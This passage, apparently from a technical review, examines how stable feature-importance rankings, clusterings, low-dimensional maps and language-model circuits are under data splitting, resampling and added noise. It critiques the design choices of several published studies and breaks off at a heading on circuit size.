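Stability varied greatly between datasets, even for the same method. Logistic ridge had an AO of 0.806 on PANCAN but only 0.224 on DNase, a DNA sequencing dataset that also has more features than observations. On each of five classification datasets, including PANCAN, models with similar accuracy also differed clearly in stability.

No method was the most stable in every case. On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, whether Gan and colleagues used the forest's built-in importance or permutation importance. Shapley values and the neural network methods gave the least stable. Linear models, the simplest, were usually more stable than neural networks but less stable than forests.

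The blank cells make the averages harder to compare. Most methods were less stable on datasets with many features, where permutation importance and Shapley values were also most likely to run out of time. Suppose two methods both score 0.7 on nine easy datasets and would both score 0.3 on four hard ones. A method that finishes everywhere averages 0.58, while one that never finishes on the hard datasets averages 0.70 if the blanks are skipped. This could inflate the average for permutation importance. Shapley values had the same advantage, which makes their low average more striking.

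Rankings were more stable in regression than in classification, and Gan and colleagues single out four regression datasets, Music, Wine, CPU and Bike. Wine, CPU and Bike have 13 features or fewer, which raises the AO expected by chance to 0.42 for Wine and Bike, and to 0.57 for CPU if the comparison stops at its seventh and last feature. Most methods scored about 0.9 on Wine, which is still high after correction for chance.

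The number of features explains much less of the overall difference between the two tasks. The chance level averages about 0.16 over the 13 regression datasets and about 0.13 over the eight classification datasets whose sizes the study tabulates, so a gap of more than a few hundredths between the tasks must have another source. Regression stability can also be high with many features, as it is for Music, which has 117 features and a chance level of 0.05.

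### The odd result on DNase

Permutation importance with a random forest had an AO above 0.9 on DNase, while every other method, including the forest's built-in importance, scored below 0.3. If a few features dominated the forest's predictions, they would probably also rank near the top by built-in importance.

Ties are a possible explanation. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* defines importance as the drop in the model's score when a feature is shuffled. If that score is classification accuracy and shuffling a feature changes no predicted class, the feature's importance is exactly zero. This could easily happen when there are thousands of features, because the others can make up for the shuffled one. It is especially likely on training data, which a forest with default settings classifies almost perfectly. If tied features stayed in column order, nearly the same top ten would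 appear every time.

The ties would have to be almost complete to explain such a high score on their own. If all the features tie at zero in two replicates, their AO is 1. If one replicate has a random feature in first place and tied columns below it, its AO with the others falls to about 0.71. For the average to exceed 0.9, at least four in five replicates must therefore have no positive scores, unless the same few features come first each time. This explanation is untested, but anyone with the stored scores could check it by counting the zeros, or by shuffling the columns separately in each replicate and recomputing AO.

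The result also affects the overall ranking of methods. If the true AO on DNase were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the average for permutation importance with forests over 13 datasets would fall by about 0.05, and by more if some of its cells are blank.

### Agreement between methods

When two methods were trained on the same part of a classification dataset, their AO was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, only a little above the average chance level of about 0.13. Methods agreed more when they shared a model or a type of model. The decision tree, the forest and XGBoost agreed with each other at around 0.4, and epsilon-LRP and Shapley values reached 0.6 when both explained the neural network. Permutation importance also tended to agree with the built-in importance of the model it explained. Agreement was higher in regression, where the chance level is also slightly higher.

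The clearest example is the SVM and logistic ridge, which are both linear and rank features by the size of their coefficients. On average across the classification datasets, they predicted the same class for 91.7% of test observations, but the AO between their rankings was only 0.34. An analyst who switched from one to the other would see almost the same predictions but largely different top ten features.

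### Are rankings less stable than predictions?

The stability of feature importance is hard to compare directly with that of predictions, because Gan and colleagues measure them on different scales. Within one method, they score the stability of predicted classes as $e^{-\text{entropy}}$. With $C$ classes, the entropy cannot exceed $\log C$, so the score cannot fall below $1/C$. With two classes, a classifier that guesses at random would still score about 0.5. AO, which they use for feature importance, has no such floor when there are many features. A classifier that always predicts the most common class would get a perfect prediction stability score of 1, however inaccurate it is.

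| Dataset | Classes | Lowest possible prediction score | Features | Chance level of AO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (emails) | 2 | 0.50 | 57 | 0.10 |
| PANCAN (tumours) | 5 | 0.20 | 13,244 | 0.0004 |
| Call (frog calls) | 10 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.25 |

The mismatch makes rankings look worse on Spambase and PANCAN but better on Call. Rescaling can change how stable a result looks. For example, the hospital patient whose predictions matched in 27 of 30 replicates had a raw score of 0.72, which drops to 0.44 when rescaled so that the floor of 0.5 becomes 0.

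For regression, the prediction score uses a standard deviation, so it depends on the units of the outcome. Gan and colleagues compare two regression methods using the squared differences between the methods' predictions, rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. One method with very poor predictions could then make all the other pairs look alike.

The comparison between methods is more convincing for classification. Even if every dataset had only two equally common classes, so that half the predictions would match by chance, the 91.7% agreement between the SVM and logistic ridge would rescale to 0.83. Their AO of 0.34 rescales to about 0.24, so the difference in scales can't explain the gap between prediction agreement and AO.

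Part of the agreement between predictions is unavoidable, though. Two classifiers that are each right for 90% of the observations must agree on at least 80% of them, because both are matching the same labels. The importance rankings have no labels to match, so high agreement between predictions is weak evidence that two models use the features in the same way.

### Does accuracy go with stability?

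Gan and colleagues tested whether accuracy and stability are related by fitting a line to the two measures, across methods for each dataset and across datasets for each method. The slope was significant for only four of the 26 datasets (Statlog and Amphibians in classification, Bike and Riboflavin in regression) and for none of the methods.

The lines for single datasets are less informative than they seem. Permutation importance and Shapley values explain a model that another method in the comparison already uses, so the 13 methods have only six different accuracies. Those six are also similar on most datasets, so the data can't show much about what happens when accuracy changes.

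The lines for single methods have at most 13 points, one per dataset. Gan and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, and they report corrected p-values of 1. With 13 tests, a corrected p-value of 1 means only that the original was at least 1/13, or 0.077. An observed correlation of 0.5 between accuracy and stability would give that result. To be significant after the correction, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in ten.

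In regression, the lines relating stability to accuracy appeared to slope upwards for all the methods. These lines aren't independent, since they come from the same datasets and partly from the same models, but the pattern fits poorly with the claim of no association. A single analysis of all the methods and datasets together would have a better chance of detecting a moderate relationship. The separate tests show that accuracy isn't a dependable guide to stability, but not that the two are unrelated.

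Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, used a different design and found a clear positive relationship between accuracy and stability. They held out 30% of each of 25 two-class datasets as a fixed test set, then trained on smaller and smaller shares of the rest to reduce accuracy. At each size they drew 200 bootstrap samples and refitted every model. They measured stability with a version of Kendall's tau that covers the top ten features and gives more weight to swaps near the top, and also recorded how often the most common top three appeared. They call this frequency an upper bound on "trueness" because no other top three can appear more often, but a method that always gives the same wrong top three would get a perfect score.

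Both scores rose with accuracy, on average across the datasets and also within single datasets. But a model trained on fewer observations is both less accurate and more affected by which observations it gets, so the design changes both at once. If the true gap between two features is one standard error with the full training data, a fresh sample has a 16% chance of reversing them. With a quarter of the data, the standard error doubles and the chance rises to 31%. This would lower stability even if accuracy stayed the same.

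The two studies therefore answer different questions. Liu and Udell show that accuracy and stability improve together when one method gets more data from the same source. Someone choosing among several models for a fixed dataset is closer to the situation that Gan and colleagues examined, where choosing the most accurate model does not ensure a stable ranking.

The studies also disagree about Shapley values. Liu and Udell found that XGBoost with SHAP gave the most stable global rankings when accuracy was low or medium, while logistic regression coefficients were the most stable when it was high. Gan and colleagues found Shapley values to be among the least stable methods. This may be partly because their main figures apply Shapley values to ridge, forests and neural networks but not to XGBoost. The way they turned local scores into global ones may also have contributed.

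### Problems with the Shapley and neural network scores

A Shapley value is positive if the feature raises a prediction and negative if it lowers it. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 to a patient's predicted risk score for every year of age, and the average patient is 60. Age contributes +5 for a 70-year-old and −5 for a 50-year-old, and its contributions add up to zero across all patients. Analysts usually take absolute values before averaging, so that age still gets a high global score. Gan and colleagues write that they sum or average the local scores, but don't mention taking absolute values. If they used signed scores, many of the global Shapley values would be close to zero however important the features were, and their ranking would be mostly noise.

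Ridge regression would make this easy to check. On standardised features, the average absolute Shapley value is roughly proportional to the size of the coefficient, so the two rankings should be about equally stable. A much lower stability score for the Shapley ranking would suggest that positive and negative values had cancelled.

The neural networks have a related problem on datasets with more than two classes. The network gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same result as 7, 6 and 5. For epsilon-LRP and Shapley values, Gan and colleagues computed each feature's importance for every class score and averaged over the classes. Averaging without absolute values would make a feature that raises all the scores equally look important, although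 it has no effect on the prediction. It would also give zero importance to a feature that raises one class's score and lowers another's by the same amount, although that feature could decide the prediction.

Guided backpropagation has a different limitation. According to its appendix, the study applied the method to a single class score, apparently the first. The ranking for the frog call data would then describe what affects the score of only one of the ten species.

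They also passed the test part of each split to guided backpropagation, although the main text says that global scores come from the training part. Test parts overlap less than training parts, which could have lowered the stability score even if the network had stayed the same.

The classification networks were also trained only briefly, with two passes through the training data in batches of ten observations. This gives about 1,900 weight updates on the Bean dataset, which has 13,611 observations, but only about 60 on the TCGA breast cancer data, which has 445. Gan and colleagues report that neural network methods were more stable on larger datasets, but the additional updates could explain some of that improvement.

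The regression networks trained for ten passes in batches of 50. For the Riboflavin data, this meant one batch per pass, so a network with 4,088 inputs got only ten updates. Its accuracy and stability were both close to zero, as expected with so little training. These points produced the significant slope for Riboflavin, so the slope reflects an undertrained network more than a general relationship between accuracy and stability.

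Some of the neural network results are still useful despite the short training, because Gan and colleagues found the networks fairly accurate on most classification datasets, and people do interpret networks that they have trained quickly. But the results can't support a general claim that neural networks have less stable importance scores than forests. Testing that claim would require training the networks until their accuracy stops improving and computing scores for all classes on a fixed group of observations.

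### Randomness in training

Some of the disagreement between replicates can come from randomness in training random forests and neural networks, rather than from the new split.

In *On the Trustworthiness of Tree Ensemble Explainability Methods*, Yasodhara, Asgarian and colleagues (2021) tested how stable feature importance is in models made of many trees, using simulations and four real datasets. They changed the inputs in one set of experiments and the model's random seed or settings in another. Global importance scores, including SHAP and "gain" (the improvement from splits on a feature), were unstable in both, and became less stable as the data got noisier or had more features. The scores were also generally inaccurate, with or without added noise.

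To tell whether instability comes from the algorithm's randomness or from the sample, an analyst can train several models with different seeds on one split and compare the agreement among their feature importances with the agreement across splits. If the two levels of agreement are similar, most of the instability comes from the algorithm, and a larger forest or an average over several networks may reduce it. If agreement is much lower across splits, most of the instability comes from the sample.

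An analyst with several models can compute importance for each and average the scores, or combine the models into one ensemble and compute importance for the ensemble. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) favours the second approach, arguing that an ensemble predicts better than its individual members, so its importance scores should have less bias. Averaging the scores of poor models can make a ranking very stable without removing the errors they share. Averaging the rankings from 100 splits has the same problem, since each ranking comes from a model trained on only part of the data.

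### An audit of educational data

Ma and Zhang provide a smaller and more detailed test. They audited seven public datasets used to predict students' results or the quality of teaching, with 145 to 32,593 observations each. A dataset had to pass four checks:

- **Better than guessing.** A linear model has a smaller average error than always guessing the mean, in at least 90% of 100 random 80/20 splits.
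- **Steady improvement.** The error varies less across splits than the average improvement over guessing the mean.
- **Better than shuffled outcomes.** The model does significantly better on the real outcomes than on shuffled ones in at least 80% of the splits tested.
- **Holds for new groups.** The model keeps at least half its $R^2$ on schools, courses or other groups that it hasn't seen.

Three datasets passed all four checks, and one, MM-TBA, failed all four. MM-TBA has 186 lecture segments and a quality score generated by a GPT model. On those data, gradient boosting (the type of model XGBoost belongs to) beat the mean in only 45% of splits. This suggests that a model's ranking isn't worth testing for stability if the model can't beat the mean, although better accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

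They then examined feature importance on three of the datasets: OULAD, which covers Open University courses; UCI Student, which covers two schools; and Higher Ed, a small dataset of university students. For each split, they recorded the coefficients of a linear model and the importance scores of a random forest. The table gives the average variation of the forest's ten highest scores (the standard deviation across splits divided by the mean) and two measures of agreement between the linear and forest rankings. Ma and Zhang report the rank correlation, and the AO follows from their published average scores.

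| Dataset | Students | Variation of forest scores | Rank correlation, linear and forest | AO, linear and forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 32,593 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

On OULAD, both models ranked the number of assessments first and had the same top three features. On UCI Student, both ranked past failed classes first but differed after that. The forest ranked absences second, while the linear model's top ten didn't include them. The AO values for the two smaller datasets are above the 0.2 to 0.3 typical between methods in the 2025 study's classification tests. They should be somewhat higher, because averaging over 100 splits removes much of the noise that affects a single split.

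Splits can also easily make coefficients look more stable than they are. On UCI Student, weekday alcohol consumption had an average coefficient of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.097 across splits, and its sign changed in only 3% of them. But the jackknife correction for 80% subsamples doubles the standard deviation, giving an estimated standard error of about 0.19. The coefficient is therefore only about one standard error from zero, and its sign could well reverse in a fresh sample of students.

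The way Ma and Zhang coded the features also affects the top ten. They turned a yes-or-no question about whether a student wants to go on to higher education into two columns, one for "yes" and one for "no". The linear model gave them coefficients of 0.270 and −0.270, so one question took up two places in the ranking. Whenever one of these columns is in the top ten, the other will be next to it, and AO counts both as agreement.

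Feature importance was most stable on the dataset that passed all four checks and least stable on the one that passed only one. Ma and Zhang call this pattern exploratory, and sample size could explain much of it. Sampling variation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Going from 145 students to 649 should therefore roughly halve it, and the average variation of the forest's scores did fall from 0.25 to 0.13. OULAD has 50 times as many students as UCI Student, so the variation should have fallen by a factor of seven, but it fell only by about half. The datasets have different features and outcomes, so the comparison can't show why the drop was smaller than expected. Randomness in the forest may be one reason, because adding students doesn't remove it.

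## Clusters and low-dimensional maps under splitting and noise

Two rankings from different subsamples still cover the same features, but two clusterings from different subsamples cover different patients. Before comparing the clusters, an analyst has to choose which patients to use. Three approaches are common, according to von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*:

- Compare the clusters from each subsample with those from the full data.
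- Compare two overlapping subsamples, using only the patients in both.
- Compare two subsamples with no patients in common, after extending each clustering to the other's patients. One way is to train a classifier on the cluster labels and use its predictions, although it's unclear what bias this introduces.

Gan and colleagues use the second approach for splits. Added noise avoids the problem, because every patient stays in the data.

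### Consensus clustering

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) shows how much two clusterings differ, but not which patients move. Consensus clustering keeps that information. The analyst clusters many random subsamples and records how often each pair of patients ends up together:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{subsamples that put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}}{\text{subsamples that contain both } i \text{ and } j}.$$

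With 100 subsamples of 70%, the denominator is about 49. A value of 1 means two patients were always clustered together, 0 means they never were, and values in between mean their grouping depends on the subsample. If the analyst sorts the patients by cluster and plots the matrix, stable clusters appear as solid blocks along the diagonal.

Allen and colleagues tried this with K-means, which looks for the $K$ centres that minimise the average squared distance from each observation to its nearest centre. Their Author dataset has 841 book chapters by four writers, described by how often 69 common words appear. The PANCAN dataset has 761 tumours of five types. Both matrices had clear blocks with four clusters for Author and five for PANCAN. But the matrices also give the uncertainty for each observation, which showed that two of the PANCAN clusters were poorly separated.

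An average ARI would not show this. Suppose five clusters are the same size, three of them never change, and the other two exchange members completely at random. The ARI is then 0.75, the same as for two equal clusters that exchange about 7% of their members.

They also compared clusterings that shared no observations. They clustered 70% of the data, trained a random forest to predict the cluster labels, and applied it to the remaining 30%. Then they clustered that 30% separately and compared the two sets of labels. The labels matched closely for Author and less well for PANCAN, where the same two clusters were confused. Part of the PANCAN disagreement may come from the small sample, since the 30% contains only about 228 tumours, with 13,244 genes each. Errors by the forest would also lower the agreement.

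### Which methods gave stable clusters

The unsupervised part of the 2025 study covers ten clustering methods and 14 datasets, with 50 replicates per method instead of the 100 used for feature importance. Gan and colleagues used both splitting and noise, but their main clustering results come from splitting.

On average, two methods were the most stable:

- **K-means++** is K-means with starting centres that are far apart.
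- **Spectral clustering with an RBF kernel** computes a similarity for each pair of observations that falls smoothly with distance. It uses these similarities to place the observations in a new space, and then clusters them there.

Single linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering, was the least stable. Hierarchical clustering starts with every observation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest members, so one observation in the gap between two large groups can cause them to merge.

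Single linkage also tends to split off outliers. Suppose it separates one extreme patient from the hospital's other patients. If two subsamples both contain that patient, the ARI between their clusterings is 1. If only one does, the method may split off a different patient in the other subsample. When this second patient is in both subsamples, the ARI is 0, although the clusterings agree about nearly everybody. A few unusual observations can therefore give single linkage a low average ARI. On some datasets the method was extremely stable. Its ARI was 0.993 on Tetragonula, a dataset of bee species, but its clusters matched the true species only moderately well.

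The most stable method varied by dataset, with no clear link to the number of observations or features. On a dataset of religious texts, for example, most methods were quite unstable, but BIRCH, which summarises the observations in a tree before clustering them, scored above 0.9.

Most pairs of methods had an ARI of around 0.5 with each other on the same data. K-means and K-means++ agreed best, at 0.812, but they were probably the same algorithm run with different random numbers, because Gan and colleagues ran K-means with scikit-learn's default settings, which start with K-means++. If so, 0.812 shows how much K-means can vary on identical data.

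### What the true labels did to the scores

All these datasets have known classes, so Gan and colleagues could give every method the true number of clusters. An analyst without labels would have to estimate the number, and might get a different answer in each replicate. If one replicate has two equal clusters and the next splits one of them in half, the ARI between them is only 0.75. The study leaves out this source of instability, so its scores are probably higher than an analyst would get in practice.

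They also used the labels to choose a distance measure for single, complete and average linkage. (Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members, and average linkage by the mean over all pairs.) For each dataset, they kept the distance measure whose clusters best matched the true classes. This selects for accuracy rather than stability, but it probably raises the stability scores too, because Gan and colleagues found that more accurate clusterings were generally more stable. They did not use the labels this way for the other methods, yet single linkage still came last.

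Gan and colleagues required the clusters to match the known classes with an ARI above 0.2. Five of their classification datasets, including the MNIST images of handwritten digits, don't appear in the clustering results. They report that clusters were much more stable than feature importance, but the easier datasets and the known number of clusters could explain some of that gap, and the two tasks also use different scores.

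### Can stability find the right number of clusters?

Analysts often use stability to choose the number of clusters. They cluster perturbed copies of the data with $K = 2, 3, 4$ and so on, and keep the $K$ that gives the most consistent clusters. They reason that a wrong $K$ forces the algorithm to merge or divide real clusters, and that it will do this differently on each copy.

In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that this reasoning can fail. Their result, which von Luxburg explains in the 2010 review, concerns an idealised K-means that always finds the best possible centres. If the population has a single best set of centres, the disagreement between clusterings of two fresh samples shrinks to zero as the samples grow. If several sets are equally good, the disagreement never disappears. The argument goes like this:

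1. The best centres for a large sample are close to a best set of centres for the whole population.
2. If there is only one best set, two large samples give almost the same centres, so they put almost every observation in the same cluster.
3. If there are several, usually because the population is symmetric, chance decides which of them each sample gives. With three equally good solutions, for example, two samples end up with different ones two thirds of the time.

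Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data the idealised algorithm is stable for every $K$, whether or not $K$ is the right number of clusters.

A simple example without clusters shows how large the effect can be. If 1,000 observations are spread evenly over a square and the analyst asks for two clusters, cutting the square into left and right halves is as good as cutting it into top and bottom halves. Two samples are therefore cut in different directions half the time, and by a rough calculation the average ARI is about 0.43. Breaking the symmetry by making the area 10% longer than it is wide creates no clusters, but nearly every sample is then cut across the longer side, and the average ARI rises to about 0.91.

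Shamir and Tishby replied to this objection in papers from 2008 and 2009. The disagreement shrinks to zero for every $K$, but multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a limit that depends on $K$. The centres vary from sample to sample by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the boundaries between clusters move with them. A small shift in a boundary reassigns many observations if the boundary runs through a dense region, but very few if it runs through a gap. When $K$ is too large, at least one boundary has to cut through a real cluster, so the clustering tends to be less stable than with the correct $K$.

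This helps only with values of $K$ that are too large. When $K$ is too small, the boundaries can still run through gaps, and the wrong clustering may look just as stable as the right one. High stability also doesn't guarantee that the boundaries are in gaps. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed examples in which the centres vary parallel to a boundary in a dense region, so the boundary hardly moves. Von Luxburg considers these examples rather artificial, however.

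The other reply is that, in practice, K-means doesn't always find the best centres. It starts from $K$ initial centres, assigns each observation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its observations, and repeats until nothing changes, so the result can depend on the initial centres. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg, in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009), use this to defend choosing $K$ by stability. They analyse two well-separated normal distributions on a line, with a starting scheme that puts at least one centre in each. With $K = 2$, the algorithm finds the same two clusters with high probability. With $K = 3$, the extra centre starts in one of the clusters and stays there, so about half the runs split the first cluster and half split the second. If the clusters have equal sizes, two runs that split different clusters have an ARI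 of 0.47, and the average over all pairs of runs is about 0.73, compared with nearly 1 for $K = 2$.

Von Luxburg therefore calls the negative result essentially an artefact of the idealised algorithm, and suspects that jumps between different solutions affect stability more than small shifts in the boundaries. This defence is reasonable for a single run of K-means, but analysts often run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the best result, which brings it closer to the idealised version. In the slightly stretched square, a single run can settle on either cut, while the best of many runs nearly always cuts across the longer side. More restarts usually give a better clustering, but they remove some of the instability that would have been a sign of a wrong $K$.

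The defence is also weak when $K$ is too small. Von Luxburg describes an experiment with three clusters and $K = 2$. K-means nearly always merged the same two clusters when all three had equal weights, but the merged pair varied when one cluster held 60% of the data. $K$ was equally wrong in both cases, but only the second dataset gave unstable results.

Both replies also assume that the clusters are compact enough for a centre to represent each one, and that there are perhaps ten of them rather than a hundred. Comparing values of $K$ also requires a baseline, because many measures of instability rise with $K$ even when the data have no clusters. One solution is to shuffle each column separately, which breaks up the clusters, and divide the instability of the real data by that of the shuffled data. In von Luxburg's experience this often made no difference, but as of 2010 nobody had compared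 the procedures thoroughly.

### Which perturbation to use

The choice of perturbation also affects which clusters look stable. Hennig (2007) compared several kinds of perturbation in a simulation study, scoring each cluster separately rather than the whole clustering. A cluster's score is its Jaccard similarity to the most similar cluster in the perturbed data, averaged over many replicates.

Hennig later put the method into software, and its help page, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, gives the default settings:

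| Perturbation | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Draws as many observations as the dataset has, with replacement |
| Subsetting | Draws a random half without replacement |
| Jittering | Adds a small amount of normal noise to every observation |
| Replacement by noise | Replaces each observation, with a probability of 5%, by a random point from a box that extends four standard deviations in each direction |

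According to the help page, the 2007 results indicate that the bootstrap is generally informative and often gives much the same answer as subsetting. That similarity fits the earlier calculation, in which half-samples and the bootstrap gave the same variance for a simple average. Jittering performed poorly. Replacement by noise sometimes gave different information, so it is worth running alongside the bootstrap, which is the only method the software runs by default.

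The difference makes sense because the bootstrap and subsetting never put an observation where there was none. If single linkage finds two groups separated by a wide gap, both will usually survive subsampling, but a few random points added in the gap could join them. With k-means, a distant point can pull a centre towards itself or take one over completely. A cluster can therefore be stable across new samples of patients and still disappear when 5% of the records are wrong.

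Jittering may have done badly because the noise was too weak. By default, the noise's standard deviation is the 5th percentile of the distances between neighbouring observations along each principal direction of the data. With 1,000 normally distributed observations, that is about 0.0002 of the data's standard deviation, which is unlikely to change the clusters much. If the simulations used similar settings, their result doesn't apply to stronger noise, such as the levels in the 2025 study.

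Strong noise, by contrast, can destroy the clusters that the analyst wants to test. In ecology, Tichy et al. (2011) warn that adding noise, or artificial sites with randomly chosen species, can introduce unrealistic combinations of species. They prefer to leave out sites at random.

The help page suggests that a valid, stable cluster should have an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.75 under the bootstrap, and that a cluster below 0.6 should not be trusted. These cut-offs aren't corrected for chance, which matters for very large clusters. If a cluster contains 90% of the patients, a random group of the same size has an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.82 with it. The help page also warns that inflexible clustering methods can produce stable clusters that are not valid.

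### Two ways to judge a map

Gan and colleagues scored two-dimensional maps both by their clusters, using the ARI, and by their neighbours, using the NN-Jaccard-AUC. The methods they compared include:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most.
- **t-SNE** turns the distances between observations into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on the map so that the probabilities there match as closely as possible.
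- **UMAP** builds a network that links nearby observations and looks for a map with a similar network.
- **A deep autoencoder** is a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers, here two, and learns to reconstruct the observation from them. The two numbers serve as its position on the map.

The two criteria ranked the methods quite differently. The autoencoder kept neighbours most consistently of all the methods, but gave the least consistent clusters.

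This could happen if a map has no clear gaps. Suppose the patients lie along a continuous band, in the same order every time. Each patient keeps the same neighbours, but a clustering algorithm has to cut the band somewhere, and a small change to the data can move the cut.

However, the two results probably also come from different perturbations. Gan and colleagues added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the neighbour results. They don't state which perturbation they used for the cluster results, but their online dashboard shows these results under splitting by default. If they used splitting, the autoencoder might be more stable under weak noise than under the loss of 30% of the data, regardless of how the map is scored. The dashboard also offers cluster results under noise, so a reader could compare both criteria under the same perturbation.

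The autoencoder's design may have contributed too. Its three hidden layers before the map have $M/6$, $M/12$ and $M/24$ nodes. Gan and colleagues don't define $M$, but it is presumably the number of features. Statlog has 19 features and Tetragonula has 13, so the last of these layers would have less than one node, or one after rounding up. The network would then have to reduce each observation to a single number before placing it on the map, and all the points would lie along a line, possibly with a bend. Gan and colleagues single out these same two datasets for the autoencoder's consistent neighbours.

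A one-node layer could produce consistent neighbours by accident. The network's activation function turns negative values into zero, so many observations could be mapped to the same point. The distances between them would all be zero, and software that breaks ties by row order would list the same neighbours in every noisy copy. This explanation is untested, but plotting the maps or counting the distinct points would show whether it is correct.

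### t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists often use t-SNE and UMAP to look for groups of cells or tumours. In the 2025 study, both did well on PANCAN but poorly on Darmanis, a dataset of gene activity in single cells. Gan and colleagues suggest that the many zeros in single-cell data may be responsible, and that selecting genes or filling in missing values beforehand would help. This comparison includes only one dataset of each kind, so other differences between the two could also explain the result.

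For most methods and datasets, neighbours were not very stable, even though the noise was weak compared with the variances of up to 5 the study also tried. On average, the clusters on the maps were most consistent for PCA and spectral embedding, which computes its map from the similarities between observations. Gan and colleagues included random projection as a baseline. It was the least stable overall, which is unsurprising because it draws new random directions each time.

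t-SNE and UMAP also use random numbers, so two runs on identical data can give different maps. PCA normally gives the same map apart from reflections. Part of the gap between PCA and the other two may therefore come from this randomness rather than from perturbing the data. As with random forests and neural networks, repeated runs on the unchanged data would show how large this part is.

The results also cover only one group of settings, since Gan and colleagues ran UMAP with 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1 between points, and t-SNE with a learning rate of 100. The number of neighbours affects the weight UMAP gives to preserving the data's large-scale structure, so a map that is stable with 15 neighbours could look quite different with 50.

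The methods agreed moderately, with an ARI of around 0.5 for most pairs. Clusters from t-SNE maps had an ARI above 0.7 with those from each of PCA, UMAP and one version of spectral embedding, but these three agreed less well with one another. A biologist who sees the same groups in a t-SNE map and a PCA map therefore can't assume that UMAP and PCA would agree equally well.

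## Circuits in language models under resampling and noise

The tests described so far refit a model, or recompute a clustering or map, on every perturbed copy of the data. Tests of circuits (small sets of a network's connections that are supposed to carry out one task) usually keep the language model fixed and change only the prompts that the analyst uses to explain it. Any disagreement between replicates therefore comes from the explanation.

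### How attribution patching scores connections

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 32,491 possible connections between its parts. Each connection carries the output of one part, such as an attention head (which moves information between words), to the input of a later part. Given the prompt "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. An analyst also writes a corrupted prompt in which a third person, Kim, gives the ball, so that nothing favours Anna over Tom.

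The direct way to score a connection is to run the model on the original prompt, replace the signal on that one connection with its signal under the corrupted prompt, and record how the model's preference for "Anna" changes. Doing this for every connection takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once from two forward runs and one backward run, which computes gradients:

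$$\text{score} \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the signal on the connection and $L$ is the preference for the right answer. If the signal falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is −0.6. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

The analyst then averages each connection's score over all the prompts, keeps the connections with the largest absolute averages, and removes any that lead nowhere. The scores for a given prompt stay the same because the model never changes. The analyst can therefore store them and recompute only the averages, so 100 replicates take little more computation than one.

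### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated the circuit as a statistical estimate and measured how much it varied. Their tasks covered indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and "Greater-Than", in which the model has to complete a span of years with a later year. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, all small by 2026 standards.

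For the main test, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, used EAP-IG to find a circuit from each, and computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of circuits. They also compared circuits from newly generated data sets and from paraphrased prompts.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data sets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
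| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| **Published average** | | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

The averages cover different tasks because Méloux and colleagues considered the subject-verb prompts too simple to paraphrase. Without that task, the three averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse. The mix of tasks matters more for circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The published average errors are 0.300 for new data sets and 0.150 for paraphrases. Without the subject-verb task, they are 0.164 and 0.148, so the gap nearly disappears.

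Bootstrap samples gave much less agreement than new data sets, which is odd. A connection's score is a simple average over prompts, so the bootstrap should vary it about as much as new data sets of the same size do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that sampling noise changes individual connections while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. This does not seem to explain the difference, because new data sets have sampling noise too.

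On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but on only 15% with new data sets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the number or source of the prompts.

The scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of GPT-2 small's connections exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the faster estimates from attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. This variation alone needn't make a circuit unstable, because averaging over 100 prompts would reduce a standard deviation equal to the mean to 10% of the mean. Strong connections should then keep their ranks. But two connections whose average scores differ by 5% can easily swap ranks, and if they are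 on either side of the cut-off, one enters the circuit and the other drops out.

### Circuit size and the proposed minimum of 0.8

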